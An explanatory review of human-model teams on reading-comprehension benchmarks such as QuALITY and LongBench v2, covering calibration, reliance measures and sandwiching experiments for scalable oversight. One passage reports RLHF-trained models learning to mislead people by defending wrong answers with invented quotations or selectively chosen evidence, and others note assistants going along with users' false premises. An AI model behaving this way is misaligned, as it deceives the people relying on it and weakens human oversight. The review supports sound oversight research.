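# Calibration training and human-model teams on reading-comprehension benchmarks: can people weight model advice well?

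## What counts as weighting a model's advice well?

A human-model team is a person who gives the final answer to a question after seeing or questioning a language model's output. Much of the team's success depends on whose answer the person chooses when the two disagree. Researchers have studied this choice on reading-comprehension benchmarks, including QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about English texts that average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested such teams on QuALITY. They conjectured that calibration training, meaning practice or feedback that makes people's stated confidence accurate, would improve the teams' confidence ratings and perhaps their accuracy. Researchers have since tested this idea only indirectly.

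One question from that experiment asks what the downside was, apart from the expense, of a night in the Jovian Chamber for Dennis, a space patrolman in the science-fiction story *The Soul Eaters*. The reader has five minutes, which is too short to read the whole story, and can consult a chat assistant that has the full text in its context. Under option B, Dennis missed a call-out to catch a space pirate and was mugged by a Martian. Under option C, he missed the call-out, was disciplined by his employer and lost his girlfriend. Suppose the reader has skimmed a few pages and leans towards B, while the assistant's replies point to C. The replies in the transcript that Bowman and colleagues print do favour C, but they are weak evidence. When the participant asked for a supporting quotation, the assistant gave a passage about a love letter and a dancer. The participant then asked whether Dennis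 ever gets mugged, and the assistant said yes but described a space battle.

The reader needs three separate skills: judging, after a few minutes of skimming, how likely B is to be right; judging how likely C is to be right; and combining the two judgments, which in the simplest case means choosing the answer more likely to be right. The reader had a little help with the second skill, knowing from the instructions that the assistant, if simply asked for the answer, would get fewer than three quarters of the questions right. But that is an average, so the reader also has to consider evidence about this particular question, such as the odd quotation.

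People can have any of these skills without the others. A reader may know exactly how often she is right and still believe every fluent reply from the model. Another may judge both his own accuracy and the model's correctly, then stick with his own answer out of pride. Training people to judge their own answers directly targets only the first skill, and any benefit to the team also depends on how well they judge the model's answers and whether they act on those judgments.

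Now suppose the reader gives B a 35% chance and C a 55% chance, picks C, and B turns out to be correct. By the usual definition, the reader weighted the advice badly, because appropriate reliance means accepting the model's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) calls this "outcome-graded" reliance and objects that it depends on something the person learns only afterwards. The paper contrasts it with "strategy-graded" reliance, under which a person should defer whenever the model's expected performance is better than their own. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, add that the usual definition can produce contradictory diagnoses. When a team scores below the model alone, the person seems to have used the model too little, yet most of the team's errors may come from accepting bad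 advice. Strategy grading seems clearly fairer for a single answer, but nobody can observe expected performance on a single question, so most experiments count outcomes and rely on luck evening out over many questions.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right at that confidence. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high it is on average. Three hypothetical readers, who each get 75 out of 100 answers right, show how much the two can differ.

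| Reader | Stated confidence | Right at that confidence | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 75% on all 100 | 75 of 100 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Ben | 90% on 50, 60% on 50 | 45 of 50, 30 of 50 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Cora | 60% on 75, 50% on 25 | 75 of 75, 0 of 25 | 42.5 points | 1.00 |

The last column holds the common measure of discrimination, the area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC). Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, define it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance level is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. (The table counts a tie as half. The formula that Steyvers and colleagues print gives ties no credit, which would put Ada at zero.)

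Ada is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Suppose each reader has a model that is right 75% of the time on every kind of question, and takes whichever answer has the higher stated chance of being right. Ada ends at 75% whatever she does, because she can't tell which of her answers to replace. Ben keeps his 90% answers, defers on the rest and reaches 82.5%. Cora could do best, but her stated confidence is so low that she always defers and also ends at 75%. If training corrected the scale of her confidence, she would keep her 75 right answers, defer on the other 25 and reach about 94%. Calibration training could therefore help someone like Cora a great deal, but it wouldn't help Ada unless it also taught her to tell her good answers from her bad ones.

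In practice, discrimination scores are modest. Steyvers and colleagues showed people a model's answer with its explanation and asked how likely the answer was to be right. People's AUC was 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own probabilities. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts most published figures for models on factual questions between 0.70 and 0.85. In its example of discrimination at this level, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers means discarding more than half of the correct ones.

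Better calibration may not help with this. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) rescaled models' confidence scores and lowered their overall calibration error, but the rescaled scores were not necessarily better at picking out errors. An adjustment that keeps the answers in the same order of confidence does not change the AUC, because the AUC depends only on that order. The same is true when a person learns in training to subtract ten points from every rating.

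### Calibration error

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, apply it to people. The researcher sorts all *N* answers into *M* bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and weights each gap by the number of answers in the bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

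Here |*B*ₘ| is the number of answers in bin *m*. The formula uses the absolute value of each gap, so overconfidence in one bin doesn't cancel underconfidence in another.

Bowman and colleagues used a different average. Their participants chose one of five confidence levels. The researchers measured the gap at each of five bins, centred on 25%, 42%, 60%, 80% and 100%, then averaged the five gaps without weights, so a bin with one answer counts as much as a bin with a hundred.

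Weighting each bin by its number of answers can change the calibration error a lot. Suppose a person gives 200 answers and their accuracy exactly matches their stated confidence at the top four levels. They choose 25% only once, and that answer is correct, so the gap in that bin is 75 points. The weighted error is under 0.4 points, while the unweighted error is 15, all of it from that one answer. The unweighted error can also be too low. A person who claims certainty on 180 of 200 answers and gets 144 of them right is badly overconfident. If the other 20 answers are spread evenly over the remaining bins, and their accuracy matches the stated confidence as closely as whole numbers allow, the weighted error is about 18 points and the unweighted error only about 5. The 2022 calibration figures are therefore not comparable with later ones that use the weighted formula.

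### Ten answers, several measures

Measuring reliance requires the person's first answer to each question, the model's answer and the person's final answer. The table below shows ten invented cases.

| Question | Correct | Person first | Model | Person final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | C | C | C | C |
| 3 | B | B | B | B |
| 4 | D | A | A | A |
| 5 | B | D | B | B |
| 6 | A | C | A | A |
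| 7 | C | B | C | B |
| 8 | D | D | B | D |
| 9 | A | A | C | C |
| 10 | B | C | D | C |

The person starts with five right answers, the model has six, and the team finishes with six. The person and the model initially disagree on questions 5 to 10.

| Measure | Meaning | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | following the model when it is wrong | 2 of 4 (questions 4 and 9) |
| Under-reliance | rejecting the model when it is right | 1 of 6 (question 7) |
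| Switch fraction | share of first disagreements in which the person adopts the model's answer | 3 of 6 (questions 5, 6 and 9) |
| Accuracy on disagreements | final accuracy on the cases of first disagreement | 3 of 6 (questions 5, 6 and 8) |

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) uses the last two measures on four-option reading questions much like these. Studies define the first two differently. Ma and colleagues count every wrong final answer that follows wrong advice as over-reliance. Their task had only two options, so a wrong final answer always matched the wrong advice. With four options, a person can ignore the wrong advice and still answer wrongly, as in question 10. Counting that answer raises over-reliance to 3 of 4. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) counts only right first answers that the person changed to wrong ones because of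 the advice, and divides by all first disagreements, which gives 1 of 6. The same ten answers can therefore show over-reliance of 75%, 50% or 17%, so anyone comparing two studies has to check the denominators first.

Complementarity means that the team scores higher than both the person alone and the model alone. This team beats the person's five but only ties the model's six, so it has none. It could have had some. Shi and colleagues call the share of questions on which the person is right and the model wrong the opportunity, Ω, and the share on which the reverse holds the risk, *R*. If someone always picked the right source whenever either had the right answer, the gain over the better of the two would be

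$$\min\{\Omega, R\}$$

Here Ω is 0.2 (questions 8 and 9) and *R* is 0.3 (questions 5, 6 and 7), so perfect choices would have raised the team's score from six right answers to eight.

### Why final accuracy is not enough

Sixteen of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed report the accuracy of final decisions, but they point out that this figure does not show whether people relied on the model appropriately. In the ten-answer example, a second person who starts with the same answers and copies the model every time also finishes with six right. Accuracy on disagreements doesn't distinguish the two people either, since it is 3 of 6 for both. But they make different errors. The copier accepts all three useful corrections and abandons both of their own right answers, while the first person accepts two of the three corrections and keeps one of the two right answers. He and colleagues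 report the share of useful corrections accepted and the share of right answers kept as separate measures, called relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.

The switch fraction is also inadequate, because it doesn't measure whether a person switched on the right questions. The first person switched three times out of six. Switching on questions 5, 6 and 7 would have given the same fraction but eight right answers.

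Guo and colleagues measure this distinction by comparing the team with two ideal decision-makers. The first has the same information as the team, and the second must also follow the model exactly as often as the real person did. The gap between the two ideals is the loss from following the model too often or too rarely. The gap between the second ideal and the team, which they call discrimination loss, comes from following the model on the wrong questions. They reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people answered four-option law-school admission questions with a model's advice. Participants followed the model more often than was ideal, but this caused very little loss. Most of the loss was discrimination loss, which suggests that telling people to trust the model less would have barely improved their results.

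A rise in average accuracy can hide a decline in people's ability to catch a model's errors. Shi and colleagues had people judge AI outputs, for example whether a plan was unsafe, and took the most common answer among three raters. In one condition, an assistant split each task into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about. Accuracy was 64.5% with this help and 62.5% without it. But on the questions that the underlying model got wrong by itself, accuracy was 21.8% with help and 36.2% without it. Shi and colleagues caution that this comparison does not establish that the assistance caused the difference.

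### Sandwiching

Oversight researchers care about those lost corrections because they expect people to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors do. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, therefore treat complementarity as a goal for oversight and study it in fact-checking. Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, is a way to study this kind of supervision with present models. Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers out of the model without expert help, and researchers check how well they did only afterwards, using experts or known correct answers. In the QuALITY version, a five-minute limit makes the participants non-experts, since an ordinary adult reader could answer most of the questions given enough time. The design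 therefore depends on how badly people do under that limit without the model.

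## How well do people answer questions about long documents without a model?

The usual figure for human performance on QuALITY without a model's help is 93.5%. Bowman and colleagues' participants averaged 48.6% when they had five minutes per question and no assistant. Reading time is the obvious reason for the gap, but the people behind the higher figure had also passed a demanding reading test, and they answered in groups of three, with the majority deciding.

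### How QuALITY was built

In *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) wanted questions that a reader could answer only by understanding a long text, so that skimming or a keyword search would usually fail. They collected 381 texts of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words. Most were fiction from Project Gutenberg, largely science fiction, and the rest were magazine articles and other non-fiction. They hired 22 freelance writers, most of whom had degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. Two writers read each text in full, and each wrote ten questions about it with four answer options per question.

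A pool of 45 crowd workers then checked the questions in two ways. In untimed validation, a worker read the whole text and answered all 20 questions. After each one, the worker also said whether it had a single best answer, how much of the text a reader would need, and which wrong option was most tempting. At least three workers validated each question. The official answer, called the gold label, was the majority answer among these workers and the question's writer, whose vote could not break a tie. Pang and colleagues kept a question only if more than half of the votes agreed on an answer and most of the workers found it answerable and unambiguous. That left 6,737 of 7,620 questions.

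In speed validation, workers first read the question and the options with no time limit. They then had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords. After that the text disappeared, and they had five more seconds to choose an answer. Five workers tried each question. If no more than two of them got it right, the question went into the hard subset, which contains 3,360 questions, or 49.9% of the benchmark.

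Workers averaged 48.2% under the 45-second limit, partly because writers earned an extra $1.20 for each sound question that most of these rushed workers got wrong. The hard subset contains questions that at most two in five rushed workers got right, so rushed accuracy on it can't exceed 40%. These questions are hard to answer with a 45-second search, but they don't necessarily require a grasp of the whole story. In 26.1% of their ratings of hard questions, untimed workers said that a reader would need at least a third of the text, compared with 21.7% of their ratings of the other questions.

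The rushed workers also improved, from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last. Pang and colleagues think the workers probably developed better ways of searching. Some questions that entered the hard subset early might not have qualified later, when the workers were more skilled. Because practice alone can raise scores by many points, a trial of calibration training on timed QuALITY would need a comparison group that practises just as much without the training.

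### Guessing without the text

The best model that Pang and colleagues tested in 2021 scored 55.4% using about 300 words of extracts that a retrieval program had picked from each text. It still scored 43.3% when it saw only the questions and options. It had trained on tens of thousands of other reading questions, and the wording of the options evidently contains clues. So people who haven't read the text may also score above 25%, the score for choosing at random.

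How well people can guess affects what a score near 50% means. Suppose a rushed reader either finds the answer or guesses. If her guesses are right 25% of the time, she has to find the answer to 31% of the questions to score 48.2%. If she guesses as well as the model did, she only has to find the answer to 9%.

How she guesses also affects how useful her confidence can be. Suppose she knows exactly which answers she found but can't tell her good guesses from her bad ones. Her AUC, which measures how well her confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance), would be about 0.82 if she guessed at random but only 0.59 if she guessed like the model. Better self-knowledge would help much less in the second case, because most of her right answers would be guesses she couldn't tell apart from her wrong ones.

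### What the 93.5% measures

Pang and colleagues estimated human accuracy by giving each of 367 questions about 20 texts to three workers who had not seen the text before. The majority answer matched the gold label on 93.5% of all questions, 89.1% of those in the hard subset, and 97.0% of the rest.

These workers were not typical readers, since only 45 of the 148 people who took the qualification test passed. To pass, they could make at most one mistake on the seven or eight clear questions about a roughly 3,000-word text, and they had to spot at least one of two deliberately ambiguous questions. Pang and colleagues later removed 11 workers for low accuracy.

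The pay also encouraged care. Workers earned $6.50 per text for untimed validation, plus $0.50 for each question where they agreed with the majority on both the answer and whether the question was sound. The bonus averaged $8.13, so on average more than half of a worker's earnings depended on this agreement.

Pooling answers also raises accuracy. Three readers who are each right 85% of the time will reach about 94% by majority vote if their mistakes are independent. Real readers tend to miss the same questions, so the individuals behind the 93.5% figure were probably better than 85%. Single workers in the main data collection agreed with the gold label 91.2% of the time, but that figure is slightly inflated because their own answers helped set the label. A careful, screened reader working alone would probably score in the high eighties or low nineties.

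Crowd workers scored much lower in a more recent study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), averaging 51.5% on questions from the hard subset. The table compares the four results. For the 45-second test, the pooled figure is the share of questions that at least three of the five workers got right.

| Experiment | Time limit | Questions | One person | Pooled answer |
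|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, untimed | none | all levels | not reported | 93.5% |
| Pang and colleagues, timed | 45 seconds | all levels | 48.2% | 50.1% |
| Bowman and colleagues | 5 minutes | all levels | 48.6% | 50.0% |
| Xu and colleagues | 10 minutes, not enforced | hard subset | 51.5% | 61.1% |

The table is not good evidence that people gain almost nothing from having five minutes instead of 45 seconds. Bowman and colleagues, who gave people five minutes, used only 100 questions and four people, so their average could easily be off by several points. Their participants earned an hourly wage with no bonus for accuracy, and the clock started as soon as the task opened. The workers given 45 seconds earned $0.20 for every right answer, could study the question before the clock started, and had several rounds of practice.

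The choice of participants matters at least as much. Bowman and colleagues left out a fifth person, who scored 89% under the same five-minute limit and seemed to be an unusually good speed-reader. Including that person would have raised the unaided average from 48.6% to about 57%. The exclusion made sense for a sandwiching experiment, but it means the 48.6% average describes people who can't read a story in five minutes and shouldn't be used as an estimate for people in general.

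The five-minute limit is also harsher than it looks. Untimed workers spent 50 to 60 minutes on a text and its 20 questions, or at most three minutes per question. That is less than Bowman's participants had, but the untimed workers could read the text once and use what they remembered for all 20 questions. Bowman and colleagues estimate that reading the text normally takes 15 to 30 minutes.

The closest to a like-for-like comparison is on the hard subset, where pooled answers were 89.1% correct for Pang's untimed workers and 61.1% correct for Xu's participants. Xu and colleagues allowed about ten minutes per question, but participants took only about three on average across a mixture of tasks, so few can have read the stories in full. They could also use the internet and AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI exclusively, so even 61.1% is not strictly an unaided score. Reading the text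 probably accounts for most of the 28-point difference, but none of these experiments varied time, pay and screening separately, so their separate contributions are unknown.

### Much longer documents: LongBench v2

Even an hour is too short for documents the length of a novel. Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024) assembled *LongBench v2*, a set of 503 four-option questions about documents of 8,000 to 2 million words, including novels, legal documents, financial reports and computer code. They recruited 97 people who held or were studying for degrees at top universities to write the questions, and chose 24 of these writers as expert reviewers. Each reviewer downloaded the document, could search it, and answered with a timer running. After 15 minutes, the reviewer could choose "I don't know the answer".

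The reviewers got 53.7% right overall. They chose "I don't know" on about 8% of the questions, and giving those answers the 25% credit of a random guess raises the score to 55.7%. The paper's conclusion gives human performance as 50.1%, apparently by mistake, since that is the score of the best model that answered directly. On the 175 questions about a single document, reviewers scored 55% and took a median of 8.9 minutes.

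The median length of those single documents was 51,000 words. At the reading speed that Bowman and colleagues assume, a person would need two and a half to five hours to read one. The reviewers were therefore searching, and their 55% score measures how often a well-educated person can find and piece together an answer in a few minutes. We can infer very little from it about how well the same person would understand the document after reading it. Reviewers did no worse on the longest material, scoring 53.7% above 128,000 words and 47.2% below 32,000. This is roughly what we would expect if people were searching and not reading, but it doesn't show that length is harmless, because the mix of tasks differed between lengths.

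The "I don't know" option also roughly shows how well people judge their own answers. Reviewers chose it on 8% of the questions and answered wrongly on about 38%. This is only weak evidence of overconfidence, because the option was meant for use only after 15 minutes, and reviewers received the same fee for each question whether they were right or wrong, which gave them a reason to settle for a plausible answer. On questions that required several documents, they scored only 36% but still stopped after a median of 6.1 minutes.

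Bai and colleagues' rule for selecting questions lowers the human score further. Reviewers sent a question back to its writer as too easy if they answered it correctly within three minutes, but a quick wrong answer did not count against the question. They rejected about 7% of submissions for this reason. Counting those as correct answers would raise the human score to roughly 57%, so the rule explains only a small part of the difficulty, although writers who knew about it presumably aimed for harder questions from the start.

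The benchmark's division into easy and hard questions is even less useful for judging people, because the researchers sorted the questions partly by whether the reviewer answered them correctly. This sorting mostly explains why reviewers scored 100% on the easy questions and 25.1% on the hard ones.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

All of these scores measure agreement with an answer key, and some answers in those keys are wrong. If 3% are wrong, a perfect reader will normally score 97%. If she is certain of every answer, she will also show a calibration error of three percentage points, even though her confidence is justified.

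Pang and colleagues report several indicators of the accuracy of QuALITY's answer key. The gold label differed from the question writer's answer on about 4% of the original questions, but the majority vote that set the label may well have corrected the writer in many of those cases. In the final test of human accuracy, workers rated 98.5% of questions as answerable and unambiguous. The majority answer of three new readers differed from the key on 6.5% of questions, a figure that includes both the readers' mistakes and errors in the key. The key's error rate is therefore probably below 6.5%, unless the new readers often made the same mistakes as the people who set the key.

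The hard subset probably has a higher rate of wrong labels than the other questions. When the answer key is wrong, a rushed worker who finds the true answer is marked wrong, which makes the question more likely to be classed as hard. The fresh readers disagreed with the key on 10.9% of hard questions and 3.0% of the others. Wrong labels could explain this gap, but so could real difficulty.

Some QuALITY questions are flawed. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges chose between answers to QuALITY questions after hearing arguments from people who had read the story. The researchers attributed some of the judges' mistakes to questions that rested on a false assumption or had a plainly wrong official answer. They examined only the mistakes, so this doesn't give an error rate for the whole benchmark.

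Other reading benchmarks seem to be considerably worse. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports problems with up to 30% of the examples in three of them, SQuAD2.0, HotpotQA and DROP. Most of the problems came from open-ended questions whose acceptable answers are hard to list in full. QuALITY's questions have four fixed options, which largely avoids this problem, so the 30% figure shouldn't be applied to it.

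For LongBench v2, Bai and colleagues checked 70 questions themselves and found 68 completely correct, which suggests an error rate of about 3%. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be as high as 10%. They also judged each answer against the evidence the question's writer had supplied, so they could have missed contradictory evidence elsewhere in the document.

Errors of this size hardly matter when people score around 50%, but when a team scores around 95%, a gain of two or three points could come from agreeing with mistakes in the answer key.

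## What happened when people answered QuALITY questions with a chat assistant?

Bowman and colleagues' participants answered 76.8% of QuALITY questions correctly in five minutes with help from a chat assistant, compared with 48.6% when they worked alone. The assistant scored at most 66.9% by itself, so the teams did better than either people or the assistant alone. Bowman and colleagues briefly propose training people's calibration in a comment on the participants' confidence ratings.

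### The experiment

The assistant was a language model with 52 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Its developers had fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes a model more likely to give replies that people rate highly.

Bowman and colleagues tested people on QuALITY with the five-minute limit and on MMLU with no time limit. MMLU is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions drawn largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited five people for each task. The researchers excluded the speed-reader from the QuALITY group and someone who scored 84% without the assistant from the MMLU group, which left four people per task.

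Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. On QuALITY, the assistant received the story automatically but not the question, so participants had to decide what to ask. They could also scroll through and search the story. They chose an answer and one of five confidence levels, from 25% to 100%, and then saw the correct answer. They were encouraged to aim for 80 or 90% correct and warned that a confident wrong answer was much worse than an uncertain one.

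Participants could press a reset button that cleared the conversation from the model's context but left it visible to them. According to the instructions, this might help because the assistant was very unlikely to contradict itself, so one mistake could affect all its later replies.

The researchers also tested the model alone in two ways. In the simple version, they gave it the question and options and took the answer letter to which it gave the highest probability. In the stronger version, the model wrote 20 different chains of step-by-step reasoning, a second model trained on human preferences picked the best one, and the first model used that reasoning to answer.

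### Accuracy and confidence

The table shows accuracy and calibration error on both tasks. The pooled rows give the result of a confidence-weighted vote among the four participants.

| | QuALITY accuracy | QuALITY calibration error | MMLU accuracy | MMLU calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 48.6% | 17 | 57.2% | 6 |
| People alone, pooled | 50.0% | 15 | 66.0% | 10 |
| Model, simple prompt | 59.2% | 7 | 57.2% | 6 |
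| Model, best of 20 chains | 66.9% | 17 | 65.6% | 16 |
| Human-model team | 76.8% | 7 | 75.4% | 12 |
| Teams, pooled | 86.0% | 11 | 78.0% | 18 |

The assistant raised accuracy on both tasks, but calibration improved on QuALITY and got worse on MMLU. Changes in average confidence help explain the difference. On QuALITY, average confidence rose from 38% without the assistant to 75% with it, and people went from about 11 points underconfident to about 2. On MMLU, it rose from 54% to 80%, and people went from about 3 points underconfident to about 5 points overconfident.

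On both QuALITY and MMLU, confidence rose eight or nine points more than accuracy did. This brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy on QuALITY, where they had started out underconfident, but made them overconfident on MMLU. The fall in calibration error on QuALITY is therefore weak evidence that the assistant made people better judges of their own answers, since it may simply have raised their confidence.

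The clues in the answer options may partly explain that pessimism. A reader who thinks she is guessing will reasonably choose 25%, but if she picks up those clues without noticing, she will be right more often than that.

### How participants checked the assistant

QuALITY participants mostly used the assistant to find evidence. One said the most reliable method was to ask a question and then request a quotation containing the answer. When the assistant paraphrased instead, participants searched the story for specific details from its reply, such as a radium gun or Jupiter. They also used facts they had already confirmed in later questions, asking, for example, why a character was not at a party rather than whether he was there.

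This worked well in one of the printed conversations. The question was whether American presidents' inaugural addresses had come to include more or fewer directives to the public. The participant asked for passages about directives, then for passages about an early president's address and a very recent one, but never asked which option was right. The assistant searched the text and described a shift from modest speeches to assertive ones. The participant made the comparison themselves and correctly chose "more".

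The method worked less well on questions of interpretation, such as what a story's message was. One participant found that the assistant was more likely to invent things or rely on very weak evidence on these questions. Keyword searches help little because the story may never state its message in words that a reader could search for. A genuine quotation proves only that a passage exists, so the reader still has to decide whether it supports the answer. In the Jovian Chamber conversation, the quotation was genuine but did not support the answer.

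Building facts into a question is also risky. MMLU participants noticed that the assistant sometimes went along with their misunderstandings, so a question with a false premise might well lead it to explain something that never happened.

MMLU participants also checked whether the model's replies were consistent, which QuALITY participants seldom did. They asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation in between. They averaged 2.0 resets per question, compared with 0.1 on QuALITY, where the time limit probably discouraged resetting. Consistent replies can still be misleading. Bowman and colleagues give the example of a conversation about a 1939 experiment on leadership, in which the participant started over for each question and got much the same account every time.

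These checks may also be weaker against a model that has become better at persuasion. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three minutes to judge a model's answers to two-option QuALITY questions, with the text available. RLHF barely changed how often the model was right, but the share of its wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one training signal and from 47% to 70% with another. After the training, the model sometimes defended wrong answers with invented quotations, which a search of the text can expose, or with selectively chosen evidence, where a search won't reveal that an important passage was left out.

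### The calibration-training conjecture

Commenting on their calibration results, Bowman and colleagues wrote that they expected that "explicit calibration training on the task would have improved these results", both for people alone and for teams. They added that this "could potentially improve raw accuracy as well by better weighting votes across participants". In support they cite a 1980 training study by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff. They did not train anyone, so their experiment tested neither claim.

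The votes in the second part are the four participants' final answers, weighted by their stated confidence. Under the paper's voting rule, one participant who claims certainty outvotes three who agree on a different answer at 60% confidence each. If that participant claims certainty too often, calibration training could stop them from overruling others who are right.

Each participant submitted one answer after talking to the model, which had no vote of its own. This differs from deciding whether to trust oneself or the model. If training changes only participants' confidence in their answers, their individual accuracy stays the same, though the group's vote may improve. To raise individual accuracy, training would have to change how people reach their answers, for example by making them check a doubtful reply before accepting it.

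The confidence ratings also combined the skills that matter for weighting advice, because a participant who chose 80% was rating an answer that came partly from their own reading and partly from the assistant. Bowman and colleagues did not record what participants would have answered before the conversation, so nobody can calculate over-reliance, under-reliance or the switch fraction from this design.

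The pooled teams got 14 of the 100 QuALITY questions wrong, so better weighting of the votes could have raised their score by at most 14 points. Bowman and colleagues report that the vote reached its maximum confidence of 99% on 89 questions and was right on 88% of them, so about 11 of the 14 errors came with maximum confidence. Better weights could correct such an error if one or two overconfident people had outvoted someone with the right answer, but not if all four had chosen the same wrong answer. The paper does not report how often each of these happened, so better weighting might also have gained nothing.

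These figures also suggest that the vote's confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones very well. About 8 of the 11 less confident answers were right, or 73%, compared with 88% of the most confident ones. Eleven questions are too few to conclude much from this difference, but someone who accepted only the most confident answers would still have accepted most of the errors.

The participants received something close to calibration training. On each of the 100 assisted questions, they stated their confidence and could then compare it with the outcome, although nobody gave them a summary of how often they were right at each confidence level. Across both tasks, accuracy rose by an average of 0.7% between the first and second halves. Three of the four participants improved on QuALITY, and two of the four on MMLU. With 50 questions in each half, chance could easily move this average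 by three points, so the result is compatible with a small benefit or none. Bowman and colleagues don't report whether calibration improved between the halves, which would have been more relevant to their conjecture.

### How strong is the evidence?

The assistant almost certainly helped these four people on QuALITY. Their gain of 28 points is far too large to blame on chance, because the standard error (the typical size of chance variation) of their average score with the assistant is between two and four points, depending on how often they missed the same questions.

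The teams' lead over the model is less certain. They scored about 10 points above the model's best result, but on the more cautious assumption the true lead could be anywhere from about 2 to 18 points. Every participant scored above 71% with the assistant, so one unusually good person didn't produce the whole lead. But we can't conclude much about how other people would do from four people recruited through one company.

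The assisted and unassisted questions were different, so some of the gain could come from the assisted questions being easier. Random selection makes a large difference in difficulty unlikely. A bigger problem is that, with different questions, we can't tell which wrong answers the assistant corrected and which right answers it made wrong. The paper reports the model's own scores only for the full validation sets, not for the 100 questions that the teams answered.

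Bowman and colleagues put the assisted questions first so that any practice effect would favour the unassisted condition. This is sensible, but fatigue would make the assistant look more useful. People who had just answered 100 questions with help, and who earned no bonus for accuracy, may also have tried less hard once they lost the assistant.

Excluding the speed-reader also inflates the gain. The paper does not give this person's score with the assistant. If it had been 89%, the same as without the assistant, the average gain for all five people would have been about 23 points instead of 28. The assistant would still look very useful, but less so for people who can already do the task. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that removing such people makes it harder to see cases where assistance doesn't help.

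A more basic limitation is that participants learned the correct answer after every question, so they could find out which ways of questioning the assistant worked and drop the others. People supervising a model on questions that nobody can yet answer would not get this feedback. Bowman and colleagues planned to let participants practise on a different task in later work. Calibration training also needs questions with known answers, and skill learned on those may not carry over to questions that nobody can yet answer.

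### Later experiments

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) repeated the MMLU half of the design on a much larger scale with newer models. Its main study had 650 participants and 396 questions, mostly in mathematics, with others in physics and moral reasoning. Some participants answered each question alone before discussing it with a model, so the study recorded their initial answers, which the 2022 data lack. With the model's help, people corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

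Whether these teams beat the model depended on how researchers tested the model on its own. On high-school mathematics, people scored 41% alone and 70 to 73% with OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o alone scored about 50% when it had to reply with a single letter and 85% when it could write out its answer freely, so the teams beat it by about 20 points in the first format and trailed it by more than 10 in the second. In Bowman and colleagues' simple baseline, the model also answered with only a letter and scored 59.2%, so its 66.9% after step-by-step reasoning is the fairer comparison for their teams.

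Chang and colleagues also found that many team errors had little to do with how people weighted advice. When people consulted GPT-4o and still missed a question it always answered correctly by itself, the model had given them the right answer in only 36% of conversations. In the rest it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the person had asked a different question or left out necessary information. Calibration training wouldn't fix that unless it also led people to ask better questions.

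Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants*, tried a similar task with a much longer document. They gave 112 people a flight manual of more than 400 pages and an assistant that could retrieve passages from it. With all three sizes of model, people using the assistant scored higher than the assistant did alone when given each question once. Everyone had access to the assistant, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would have done with only the manual.

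Newer models have also raised the score a team has to beat on QuALITY. Xu and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini alone answered 80.6% of their hard-subset questions correctly, which is more than the average team in 2022 scored on questions of all levels.

Of the later QuALITY experiments, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, by a group that included Bowman, focused most on confidence. Its judges saw only short quotations from the story. They questioned either a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, or two advisers who argued for opposite answers. The judges stated a probability for each answer and were later scored on the logarithm of the probability they had given the right one. Under this rule, people get the best average score by stating their true beliefs. The interface showed the judges in advance what they would score for each possible correct answer,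 and a leaderboard ranked them by average score.

Even with this feedback, calibration errors ranged from 11 to 17 points across the versions of the experiment, and judges were overconfident in the 90% to 100% range in all four. When people argued both sides, judgments made with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time. An earlier QuALITY experiment, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), had also tried to reward caution. Its incentives favoured abstaining below 60% confidence, but judges still reported more confidence than the researchers expected.

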